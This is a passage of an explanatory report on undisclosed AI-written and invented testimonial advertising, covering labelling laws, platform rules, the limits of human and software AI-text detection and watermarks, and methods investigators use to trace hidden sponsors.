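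UK consumer law has the same effect, with larger penalties. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake consumer reviews, which it defines as reviews that are presented as a person's genuine experience but are not. It also bans reviews that conceal an incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. A story that mentions an app only in passing may not count as a review, but the Act also forbids traders to pose as consumers.

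In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD) handles such questions through voluntary self-regulation. Its vice president has said that a virtual persona "cannot have used a product," which rules out testimonials from AI characters but not every appearance by one. Protzmann, an attorney at the NAD, argues that if an advertisement's main deception is to imply that a human being endorses the product, the words "AI-generated" are insufficient because the endorsement is still untrue. An advertisement therefore cannot have an invented narrator say "I am human" and rely on a notice to correct the claim.

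The ASA and the NAD agree on most of this, but they could differ over an advertisement labelled so prominently that viewers see a character rather than a customer. The ASA does not rule out allowing such an advertisement. Protzmann's argument is also compatible with it if the character claims no personal experience, though the advertisement is then no longer a confession.

In July 2026, a New York Times video report found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans, according to MediaPost.

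### What the platforms require

TikTok has required creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video since 2023. Creators must also switch on a separate commercial content setting when they promote a product. A promotional text post that a chatbot wrote needs only the commercial content setting. Moore's experiment with Janie suggests that TikTok enforces neither rule reliably.

In 2025, Meta required people to label realistic video and audio that they had made or altered digitally, but not still images. Meta could add its own label if it detected that AI had made an image. The creator of the weeping woman in a carousel could therefore post her on Instagram without a label, but would have had to label a realistic video of her speaking. Creators whom a business pays must use the "paid partnership" label for both images and video.

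In 2025, Reddit had no site-wide rule requiring labels on AI-written posts, though it had a "brand affiliate" tag for commercial posts. Individual forums can set stricter rules, and r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI-written comments when the Zurich researchers posted theirs. On most of Reddit, the plain-text confession breaks the rules because it is hidden marketing, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

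### The two confessions compared

The table covers cases where the seller knows how its agency made the posts and the image is a still photograph. An AI label here means a notice that viewers can see.

| Rule | Plain text | Same text with an AI-generated face |
|---|---|---|
| New York law | Escapes | AI label probably required |
| EU Article 50 | Escapes, unless a health claim or similar brings it in | AI label required, on the Commission's reading |
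| UK advertising codes | No AI label, but must not mislead | No AI label, but must not mislead |
| NAD | Unacceptable as a false endorsement | Unacceptable, even with an AI label |
| TikTok | No AI label; ad disclosure required | AI label and ad disclosure required |
| Meta, 2025 rules | No AI label; ad disclosure required | No AI label for a still image; ad disclosure required |
| Reddit, 2025 rules | AI label only if the forum requires it | AI label only if the forum requires it |
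| FTC review rule | Breach | Breach |

Rules that require AI labels usually apply only when an ad includes a face. This makes some sense, since a photograph seems to prove that the narrator exists, while readers know that anybody can type a story. But the Reddit posts that marketers plant for chatbots to read don't need faces, so these laws barely cover them.

### Whether AI labels help

Supporters of labelling argue that people have a right to know when the person they are looking at doesn't exist. According to the law firm MSK, the justification for New York's bill warned that undisclosed synthetic performers undermine people's ability to "distill fact from fiction". Which?, a British consumer group, has called for clearer disclosure and cites a test in which 70% of people failed to identify every real and fake video correctly, according to TechDefused's *AI influencers are selling you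 products as real customers*. People may be better at spotting fakes than that figure suggests. If the test had six videos, people who judged each one correctly 82% of the time would get at least one wrong about 70% of the time.

Some supporters also want to protect jobs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the biggest backer of New York's law, according to the Associated Press report *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but it does not help viewers judge a confession. If a seller replaced the synthetic woman with an actress who wept over injections she had never taken, the ad would no longer need an AI label, and viewers would be just as wrong about the story.

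Critics use cases like that to argue against special rules for AI. In *Beyond Simple Labelling*, the International Council for Advertising Self-Regulation argues that countries already ban deceptive advertising, so a compulsory label makes sense only if generative AI is unique. The American Association of Advertising Agencies said that New York's law would mean "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process". Both organisations represent the industry that would have to do the labelling, but the council's argument is sound as far as deception goes, since the 1927 advertisement with the invented piano student would comply with every AI rule in the table.

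The labelling requirement also applies to honest advertisers. If a patient who is embarrassed about her weight asks a company to tell her true story through an AI-generated face, Article 50 would require the same notice as for an invented story, and viewers might dismiss both. Dishonest advertisers can leave the label off, and hardly any of the AI-flagged Meta advertisements in Rijo's report mentioned AI. If only honest advertisers label their work, viewers may come to trust unlabelled faces more.

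Deceivers ignore labelling rules, but they also ignore the rules on fake customers, so this is a weaker objection to labelling than it seems. A labelling rule gives investigators something simpler to prove. To show that a testimonial is false, they may have to find the narrator or establish that she never used the app. Under New York's law, they only have to show that software made the face and that the advertiser knew. The law's low penalty makes this advantage less valuable, but Article 50's fines are large enough to matter.

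Experiments have not yet shown how a label would change trust in a confession. In the 2025 study by Meguellati and colleagues, people were less likely to choose advertisements they recognised as AI-made. But those advertisements were not labelled, and people may have recognised the clumsiest ones, which they would have disliked anyway. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in 2026 and found that it did not change their chatbot's influence, but almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine.

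The two results are compatible if a label matters mainly when it tells people something they had not realised. A label on an obviously synthetic woman would then change little, but on a convincing one it could drive away many customers. If so, the sellers with the most convincing narrators have the strongest reason to leave the label off.

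## Testing whether a machine wrote the story

When a seller leaves off the AI label, someone else has to work out whether a machine wrote the story. Most people judge by reading the text, which is about as accurate as guessing unless they use AI a lot themselves. Software can do much better on long, unedited passages, but a confession on TikTok may be only a few sentences long.

### Judging by eye

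Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages, some written by people and the rest by AI models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. They hardly improved when the researchers paid them for correct answers (51.6%) or immediately told them whether they were right (51.2%).

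The models in those experiments are long out of date, but the participants' mistakes are still relevant because participants tended to make the same ones. They took first-person wording, contractions and family topics as signs of a human writer, but first-person wording and family topics were no more typical of people than of AI. Confessions rely on both, as in "I hid my GLP-1 from my sister for 6 months."

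Participants were slightly more likely to think a profile was AI-written if it had grammatical errors, although profiles with errors were 15% less likely to be AI-written. Repetition and nonsense were better clues, and people who relied only on those two could have reached 58.8% accuracy. Jakesch and colleagues then trained software on the participants' guesses to select AI profiles that would seem human. New participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people.

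Product reviews are closer to advertising. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT's o1 model write 25 more, telling it to vary the length, keep the tone casual and include some typing errors. They showed all 50 to 288 British adults, who knew that some were fake. Participants classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly. They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews as real, and 64.2% of the fake ones. Those who felt surer of their answers were no more accurate.

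The participants were most suspicious of glowing reviews, which helped them catch fake ones but also led them to reject genuine ones. A confessional advertisement largely avoids this suspicion because it starts with shame or misery, and the narrator may never praise the product.

Asking a chatbot was no better. Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading models, which scored between 35.6% and 50%. Each model judged every review three times, and o1 recognised its own fake reviews only once in 75 attempts. Newer models may do better, but a moderator shouldn't assume so without testing them.

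#### People who use AI to write

Some people who often use AI for writing are very good at recognizing AI-written articles. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on 150 articles from American publications such as the Associated Press and 150 AI-written counterparts with the same headlines. Four readers who seldom or never used AI for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch, but they also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five readers who often used it for writing, and had no training in detection, identified 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of those five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been further rewritten to hide their origin.

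The five readers mentioned vocabulary, including words such as "crucial" and "testament", in 53% of their explanations. They also noticed lists of exactly three things, sentences built on "it's not just this, it's this", and quoted people who all spoke alike. One reader watched for names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude.

Individual readers were less reliable. One caught only five of the 30 articles by the more advanced o1-Pro model and none of the 30 it had written to escape detection. Like Jakesch's participants, this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

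Russell and colleagues chose these five partly because the first had done so well, so they don't represent AI users in general. The articles were also professional journalism of up to 1,000 words, and the researchers make no claim about social media posts. The telltale words have probably changed since.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at an American public policy school rate how likely it was that AI had written applicants' personal essays. Each officer read up to 100 essays of 250 to 500 words. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had no confessions of AI use to check against, so they used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to decide which essays AI had written.

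These studies differ in the length of the texts and the experience of the readers, and both probably matter. Someone who uses AI every day may well judge correctly whether it wrote a 400-word Reddit post, but nobody has shown that they can do so for two sentences on a selfie.

### The Margaux Blanchard essays

In April 2025, Business Insider published two first-person essays, two days apart, by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard. In one she described having her first child at 45. In the other she said remote work was good for her as a parent but bad for her as a person. Tobitt (2025) investigated her work for the trade publication Press Gazette in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, and found that at least six outlets had published her but no record of any such journalist.

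Blanchard's downfall began when she offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a magazine called Dispatch, a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, but that was only an impression. He searched for the town and found nothing, because it does not exist. When Blanchard said she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests, he asked to see them, and she ignored the question.

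Other checks supported the same conclusion. Press Gazette could not trace people quoted in her articles, including a Chicago wedding officiant who supposedly specialised in online ceremonies. According to Tobitt's follow-up, *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*, Wired said an unusual payment request had given her away. The magazine had published and withdrawn her article about couples marrying in video games.

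Business Insider took down both essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's enquiry. It later deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 other names, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The editor in chief attributed the deletions to concerns about "the authors' identity or veracity" in a staff memo reproduced in Roush's *Business Insider EIC* (2025). One author, "Tim Stevensen", had two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" in another four months later. Reverse-image searches also showed that some authors' photographs came from elsewhere online, according to Roush's *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays*.

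No seller seems to have been behind these essays, and the motive may simply have been the fee, reportedly about $230 at Business Insider. They were not confessional advertisements, but editors who publish personal stories for a living accepted them, and people exposed them without having to prove that AI was involved. Furedi thought Blanchard could get away with writing for Business Insider about mental health, but not with reporting from a place. An essay about becoming a mother at 45 doesn't depend on a town that an editor could look up.

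### How detectors work

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, some learn from examples, and some look for a watermark that the model's maker has built into the text.

AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, and a detector can test for this. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. The detector gives a finished text to a model, scores how likely each token was, averages these scores, and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. Binoculars, a well-known example, compares the scores of two models.

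An average based on few tokens is unreliable because one odd word can move it a long way. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated the effect. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human passages that are *N* tokens long, the rate for shorter passages of *n* tokens is 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/*N*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*. The rate is 5% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter.

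This assumes that short human passages are as predictable on average as long ones, which is true of Binoculars' scores. With a simpler score based on a single model, short human passages looked much less predictable than long ones. The old threshold then flagged hardly any human passages but also missed nearly all the AI ones.

Janga and Zhan also calculated how much text a detector needs. The length is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the average scores of human and AI text, so if a new model halves the gap, the detector needs four times as much text. In their simulation, a detector needed about 300 tokens, or roughly 220 words, to catch 80% of AI passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

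Developers can also train software to tell human writing from AI writing by giving it many labelled examples of each. GPTZero and its competitor Pangram work this way. GPTZero classifies each document as "AI written", "human" or "mixed" and gives a confidence level.

A detector may fail on kinds of writing it wasn't trained on. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate and said it had trained the tool on sources including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the tool to work only on academic writing, and that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

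Workado settled, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0, according to the FTC. The order bars the company from making claims about its detectors' accuracy without reliable evidence, and required it to email eligible customers about the order. Anyone buying a detector to check confessions should ask the seller for its error rates on short, informal first-person posts, since a good score on student essays doesn't show how accurate it is on those.

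**Watermarks.** A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method used by Claude, the company's AI model. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word could equally be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number would decide between them, but the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices across a passage match those the key would have produced.

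Each company has its own key, so a test for Claude's watermark can't show whether ChatGPT wrote a text. Anthropic's watermark is based on SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Google already uses it on most of its AI-generated text, according to the Australian Computer Society. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark ChatGPT's text too, starting in Europe (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). The companies are doing this largely because the EU's AI Act requires them to mark AI-generated text, except very short text.

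Most people cannot run these tests. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. Anthropic lets groups such as regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers apply for a private preview of its detector, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The list does not mention volunteer moderators or private lawyers.

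### How accurate detectors are

#### Short texts

Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, along with AI passages from two small models. The middle column shows how many AI passages Binoculars caught when they reset the threshold for each length to wrongly flag about 5% of human passages. The last column shows how many human passages it flagged when they instead kept the threshold for 200 tokens.

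| Length | AI passages caught | Human passages wrongly flagged by the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 tokens | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 tokens | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 tokens | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A hundred tokens is about 75 words. A moderator who sets the detection threshold for passages of that length will miss seven in ten AI passages. If the moderator instead uses the threshold for longer texts, almost one in five human writers will be wrongly accused.

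Other detectors also struggle with short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability test, caught 72% of longer AI texts but only 32% of those cut to 50 words. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% on longer texts to 74% on short ones, but it also flagged 61% of 50-word texts written by people. Binoculars held steady in the same test, unlike in Janga and Zhan's, so results from one collection of texts may not carry over to another.

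*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that the best detector scored about 7.5% higher on social media posts of more than 150 characters than on posts of 50, and that text from larger models was harder to detect. Janga and Zhan's passages were written by models that are small by current standards, so detectors may do worse on a seller's ad copy than their figures suggest.

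Detectors trained on examples do much better on longer texts. A 2025 University of Chicago study found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have written any, and it flagged virtually none. These essays were full of personal history, so they are better evidence about confessions than news articles would be, but even the shortest was about 250 words long.

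Requiring two different detectors to agree can reduce false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. The number of pages flagged by both was 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts and the mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.25%. However, requiring both flags also lets more AI text through.

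#### Edited and mixed texts

Editing makes detection harder, whoever does it. By OpenAI's figures, its watermark test catches about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of flagging no more than 1% of unmarked ones. The catch rate falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

In Russell and colleagues' tests, GPTZero detected every article that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, 77% of o1-Pro's articles, and 47% of those that o1-Pro had written to escape detection. Pangram detected 90% of that last group, and Binoculars detected 7%. Each group had only 30 articles, so these figures are rough.

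Honest writers produce mixed texts too. If a patient writes her own story and asks Claude to correct only the grammar, the text may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to register. If she asks for a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the translation will carry the full watermark. A test could therefore flag a true story that she wrote in Polish and had Claude translate, and miss a seller's invented one that a copywriter had heavily revised.

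#### Non-native writers and other languages

Earlier research found that several detectors tended to mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI text, possibly because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. Newer tools may have corrected this. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged more international applicants, or more of those who had taken an English test for foreign students. But these people were applying to a competitive master's programme, and many probably wrote English very well. Someone who posts on Reddit in halting English could still be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged.

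The choice of detector also matters greatly. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study of 13 detectors in which the share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Free tools can fail completely in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages and rated human text as more machine-like than AI text. Investigators looking at Danish testimonials like those TjekDet found should therefore test a detector on ordinary Danish posts before relying on it.

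### Clues in a short confession

The following confession is invented, and so is the budgeting app in it.

> I've hidden £6,400 of card debt from my husband since our wedding in March 2023. Last Tuesday he found the letters in my gym bag. I thought he'd leave. He quietly made tea and said, "It's not the money, it's that you were alone with it." We sat up until two putting everything into Pocketmoth, which my friend Sarah at the hospital swears by. Yesterday we closed the first card. Our twins start school on Monday and I can finally buy them proper shoes. I'm crying on the bus writing this. Has anyone else told their partner?

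The story has 97 words, or about 130 tokens. A predictability test like the one in the table would catch between 29% and 59% of AI passages of that length, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that a person wrote it.

Many readers would believe the story because the narrator says "I", uses contractions and talks about her family. Jakesch's participants mistakenly relied on the same cues. A regular AI user might be suspicious of the word "quietly" and the "this isn't X, it's Y" construction, which Anthropic describes as habits of AI models, or of the name Sarah, which Russell and colleagues often found in AI-written text. But people also write this way, and many hospital workers are called Sarah.

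| Detail in the story | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The twins start school on Monday | Compare it with the date of the post and the local school calendar |
| A husband since 2023, and twins | Read the account's other posts for a different family |
| They put everything into Pocketmoth | See whether the app was on sale then and can do what she describes |
| They closed a card within a week | Ask where the money came from, since nothing in the story explains it |
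| Any photograph with the post | Run a reverse-image search |
| The distinctive sentences | Search for them, in case other accounts have told the same story |

These checks are like the ones that exposed Blanchard and "Tim Stevensen". They mostly help establish whether the narrator is real, which matters more under the FTC's review rule than whether AI wrote her lines. They can also cast doubt on an honest person, because people change details to protect their families, as a woman hiding debts might. A mismatch is a reason to ask the narrator about it, and her answer may be more useful than the post, as Blanchard's was when Furedi asked for her records.

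### What a positive result proves

A positive result from a detector means that the wording resembles AI text. How much weight it deserves depends on the detector's error rate for that kind of text and on how common AI-written posts are among those examined. A watermark is stronger evidence, but Anthropic says that even this shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish a story Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited.

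Neither result shows that anyone paid for the story or that it is false. For example, in October 2025 the New York Times published Kate Gilgan's essay about losing custody of her son while she was drinking heavily. Some months later, another writer accused her of using AI, based only on the essay's style, and other people ran it through detectors. Gilgan told Harrison Dupré, in an interview for *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*, that she had used several chatbots as a "first reader" for advice on structure and tone, but had not pasted in any of their text. The suspicion of AI therefore had some basis, but Gilgan is a real person who had been trying to write about the experience for about 15 years, and no hidden advertiser was involved. She did want to find a publisher for a novel based on the experience.

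A negative result proves even less. The text may be too short, it may come from a model that has no watermark or that the detector doesn't recognise, or someone may have edited it. A person may also have written it for money. The Miami creator's captions for Tea could pass every test as human work and still be advertising.

The result matters most where a rule depends on the use of AI, as in a forum that bans undisclosed AI writing, or under Article 50 if a confession counts as informing the public about health. Even there, Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. A moderator who finds a flagged post about weight-loss injections could ask whether the poster had help with the writing, so that a patient who used a chatbot to tidy up her notes can say so.

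## Finding the hidden sponsor and deciding what to do

To find a sponsor, investigators examine the post, compare it with what other accounts publish, and look for records such as contracts and advertising archives. Usually only the records prove payment, but the post and the accounts help investigators decide whose records to look for. Software that recognises machine writing cannot identify who paid for a story.

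### Clues in the post

Readers can start with the point where the product enters, usually after the worst is over. In the invented story about £6,400 of card debt, the husband and the twins have no names, but the budgeting app does. If the story would be the same with a spreadsheet, the brand may be there as advertising, though people who are pleased with an app also name it for no particular reason.

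*CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes guidelines for people sorting posts from RedNote, a Chinese platform full of shopping tips, into covert advertisements and genuine recommendations. One sign of a covert advertisement is help with buying, such as a link, ordering instructions or an invitation to continue in a private chat. These may appear in a picture or comment instead of the main text. Covert advertisements also tend to exaggerate and focus on one product or brand, while genuine posters more often compare rival brands or mention faults.

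A confession can avoid most of these signs because the narrator talks mainly about herself, so the comments need as much attention as the story. The narrator can wait to name the product until somebody asks how she did it, and that question may come from the seller's second account. A moderator who looks only when the post first appears will miss that exchange.

The narrator's implied claims about the product are often easier to check than her stories about her family. An investigator can install Enzo and compare its reminders with the one in the WellWithHer screenshot. A mismatch would suggest that somebody made the screenshot without using the app, but even a perfect match would prove little, since the seller has the app too.

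A reverse-image search can find a narrator's photograph on a stock-photo site or in an older advertisement. It won't find a newly generated face, but producers may still reuse parts of a picture that viewers ignore. For example, two ads with different narrators and stories might show the same phone lock screen, with the same time and battery level.

### Clues across accounts

Repeated posts are much harder to explain away than a single one. According to ReddVisible's *The Reddit Detectives Hunting Fake Brand Conversations*, one user praised the same skincare spray for months in several Reddit forums. The comments repeatedly mentioned its 0.02% concentration and an endorsement from an eczema association, in the same self-mocking tone. Members of r/SkincareAddiction noticed, and a moderator banned the account and set up a filter for the brand.

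An investigator can search for a distinctive sentence, or strip the names from several stories and compare the plots. An account's history can also be a clue, as with the Tea accounts that promoted nothing else and the Reddit accounts that moved from cat pictures to business software. If six supposedly unrelated women always publish within the same few minutes, one person or scheduling program may be running all six accounts. Posting at the same general time of day is weaker evidence, since unrelated women may all post around nine in the evening after putting their children to bed.

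In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh tried to measure such patterns in six forums about knives. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, first used the sales pages of companies that sell Reddit comments to predict the signs of a paid campaign. One company charged $9.99 for a comment and $699.99 for a hundred, posted from "real, aged accounts". Vijeh expected a campaign to produce a few accounts that write an unusually large share of the recommendations and nearly always name the same brand. These accounts would also be new or have hidden histories, post little outside the knife forums, and link to shops.

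Vijeh collected 51,129 comments and scored the 987 commenters who had written at least ten on how often they named a brand and how consistently they named the same one. The top 5%, 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy. To see what chance would produce, Vijeh left every mention in place and shuffled the commenters' names among them 1,000 times. The 49 accounts were then credited with 7.9% on average. The difference is about 50 of the 1,471 mentions, which is small overall, but the 49 accounts wrote 31% of one brand's mentions, against an expected 8%.

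Then Vijeh looked at the full Reddit histories of those accounts. The accounts were typically four and a half years old and had posted in 66 forums, much like those in a comparison group. Enthusiasts, or employees posting in their free time, could produce the same pattern as paid accounts, so Vijeh concluded that the recommendations were concentrated but could not tell why. The histories don't rule out payment either, since the vendors advertise that their accounts are old and well prepared.

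Vijeh first collected comments soon after each post appeared. The 49 accounts' share was 7.6%, too close to the expected 7.1% to tell the two apart. The pattern appeared only in a second collection, from posts at least two days old.

An account's history is weaker evidence about a confession than about a post on knives. People who want to write about debt, addiction or an affair often open a new account so that nobody they know will recognise them, and they may post in only one forum. PPC Land reports that bot farms use Reddit's option to hide past posts to conceal coordination, but people with good reason for privacy, such as a woman afraid of her husband, may use it too. An empty profile is therefore a poor reason to disbelieve a painful story, though the same plot from fifty empty profiles is grounds for suspicion.

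### Records outside the post

Public advertising archives are the quickest place to look. TjekDet used Meta's Ad Library to find the invented Danish customers, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive that names whoever paid for each advertisement. These archives mainly cover advertisements bought from the platform, so they don't show payments a seller makes directly to a creator, which is how Tea's creators seem to have been paid. If the seller later pays to show the creator's post to more people, the post should appear, so searching for the account's name as well as the brand's can help.

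An affiliate link contains a code that identifies whom the shop should pay. If a link appears under a story, the narrator or whoever runs the account probably earns a commission. If two supposedly unrelated narrators use the same code, the same person or company is probably collecting the money. The link doesn't show that the brand wrote the story, or even that anyone at the company has read it.

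Contracts and briefs are better evidence because they identify the parties and may set out the story. If a brief written before a creator installed the app describes how it saved her marriage, that is evidence that she was paid and that the story was made up. Outsiders rarely see these documents, but creators advertise their work in portfolios, agencies describe campaigns to attract clients, and former staff sometimes talk. The non-disclosure agreements in the British campaigns make this information harder to get.

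The FTC can compel a seller, an agency or a platform to hand over documents by issuing a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Someone who has filed a lawsuit can also ask a court for subpoenas, which may force the platform to reveal who registered an account. American courts often want some evidence for the claim before they let a plaintiff unmask an anonymous poster, which protects honest people who confess under a false name.

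Investigators should save the posts, comments, profile and dates before contacting a seller, because the evidence may disappear, as many of the Tea videos did.

### Sponsorship classifiers

A sponsorship classifier is software that estimates whether a post is advertising, including posts written by AI. Developers either train it on posts that people have already labeled or describe the task to a large language model. In both cases the estimate is based on how the post looks and reads, because the software has no access to payment records.

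#### Covert advertisements on RedNote

Zheng and colleagues built the CHASM dataset from RedNote posts they gathered in September and October 2024, using three new accounts with no browsing history. They left out posts with an advertising label. Five students who used RedNote every day judged 612 of the remaining 4,992 posts (12.3%) to be covert advertisements and found that another 1,127 mentioned products without trying to sell them.

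The researchers' definition requires a covert advertiser to be earning money from the brand, but the students could see only the posts. Their initial agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers then had three people vote on every post about a product, which raised accuracy on a set of test questions from 78% to 94%. The researchers had agreed on the answers to those questions through discussion, so CHASM measures whether software agrees with careful readers, who can misjudge which posters were paid.

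Zheng and colleagues tested 15 AI models. GPT-4o did best without special training. It caught 84% of the covert advertisements, but its precision, the share of flagged posts that were covert advertisements, was only 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92%, with a precision of 27%. The researchers ranked the models by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and the share caught (*R*) as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low. GPT-4o scored 0.60. Showing the models examples helped only a few, and a longer description of the criteria did not help.

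Training on the sorted posts worked better. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, from 0.42 to 0.76. The trained model caught 73% of the advertisements, and 78% of the posts it flagged were advertisements. Newer models may do better without this training, but a platform would still have to test them on its own posts.

Zheng and colleagues also examined some of the mistakes. Of GPT-4o's 46, 22 were accusations without enough evidence, six of them about posts that did not concern a product. The trained Qwen model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Of its 34, 12 were missed clues in the comments, such as a shopping link. The model did much worse when the researchers retrained it without the comments or without the pictures. A program that reads only the caption of a carousel like WellWithHer's would miss the app. The researchers recommend checking a post again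 as comments arrive and comparing it with the account's earlier posts, though they could not make that comparison themselves because they had collected no information about users.

#### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Other researchers built the Webis Generated Native Ads datasets by collecting real answers from AI search tools and having language models insert advertisements into some of them. The 2024 version has 11,303 answers, 6,401 of them with an advertisement. The 2025 version covers more search tools and models, and has 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with advertisements.

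The 2025 dataset was made for a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem. *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry. Its two classifiers used only the chatbot's answer, not the user's question, and reached F1 scores between 0.99 and 1.00.

These scores are far higher than any on RedNote, probably because the task is easier. In these datasets, a model has added a promotional passage to an answer already written by someone else's system, so a classifier can look for the part that doesn't fit. In a confession, one writer builds the whole story around the product.

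In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when advertisers change their style to avoid detection. They trained seven classifiers on the 2025 dataset, then rewrote the advertisements in the test answers to be open or covert, and emotional or rational, using newer language models for some of them. A small classifier called MiniLM caught 94% of the original advertisements but only 63% of the covert, rational ones written by the newer models. A simple classifier based on word lists fell from 91% to 43%. The best classifier, which marks the exact words that belong to an advertisement, still caught 99%.

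Emotional advertisements were easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons. That may not help with confessions, because an emotional sentence that stands out in an answer about last-minute flights would look normal in a forum where people write about their marriages.

#### Undisclosed influencer posts

Gui and colleagues tested three language models on 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers: the 127 that experts judged to be hidden advertisements, 424 ordinary posts, and 592 disclosed advertisements from which the researchers removed the disclosure. The best model reached an F1 of 0.93, and a much simpler word-counting program reached 0.88. On 95 posts that the experts disagreed on or were unsure about, the models' scores fell by more than 10 points and the simple program's by more than 30.

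Most of the advertisements in this test came from people who had been willing to disclose them, so the 0.93 may overstate how well the software works. On the hidden ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well, but GPT-5-nano did worse than the program that counts words.

Gui and colleagues also asked the models to justify each decision under the Dutch advertising code. Without the text of the code, the models failed to cite a rule in about 80% of their explanations, and sometimes made one up. With the text, they cited rules far more often, but a legal scholar who read four explanations closely compared the results to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". Some conditions in the code depend on facts that no post contains, such as the relationship between the advertiser and the person posting. Moderators should therefore check a model's explanation before using it in a removal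 notice or complaint.

### What Reddit says about its methods

Reddit looks for suspicious behaviour from the moment somebody creates an account. The Star quotes the company as saying it uses large language models to catch "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behaviour". According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, Reddit also checks how quickly an account tries to write or post, and may ask one that behaves like a bot to prove that a human runs it.

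Reddit updated its rules to ban scripts and AI agents from creating accounts. A person may still run one automated account if it is labeled and follows the other rules. These measures target automation, so they would probably not catch someone hired to write about her marriage from her own phone.

In the second half of 2025, Reddit's systems, rather than its users, raised 86.4% of the flags that led staff to review a post or comment. Volunteer moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the same period, 68.6% of them with automated tools such as AutoModerator, which applies rules that the moderators set. Many of the 81 million were off topic or badly formatted.

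PPC Land notes that when Reddit published its spam figures, it did not describe in detail how its systems work. Reddit has good reasons to keep those details from marketers, but its announcements also give no false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest posts its software removes along with the planted ones.

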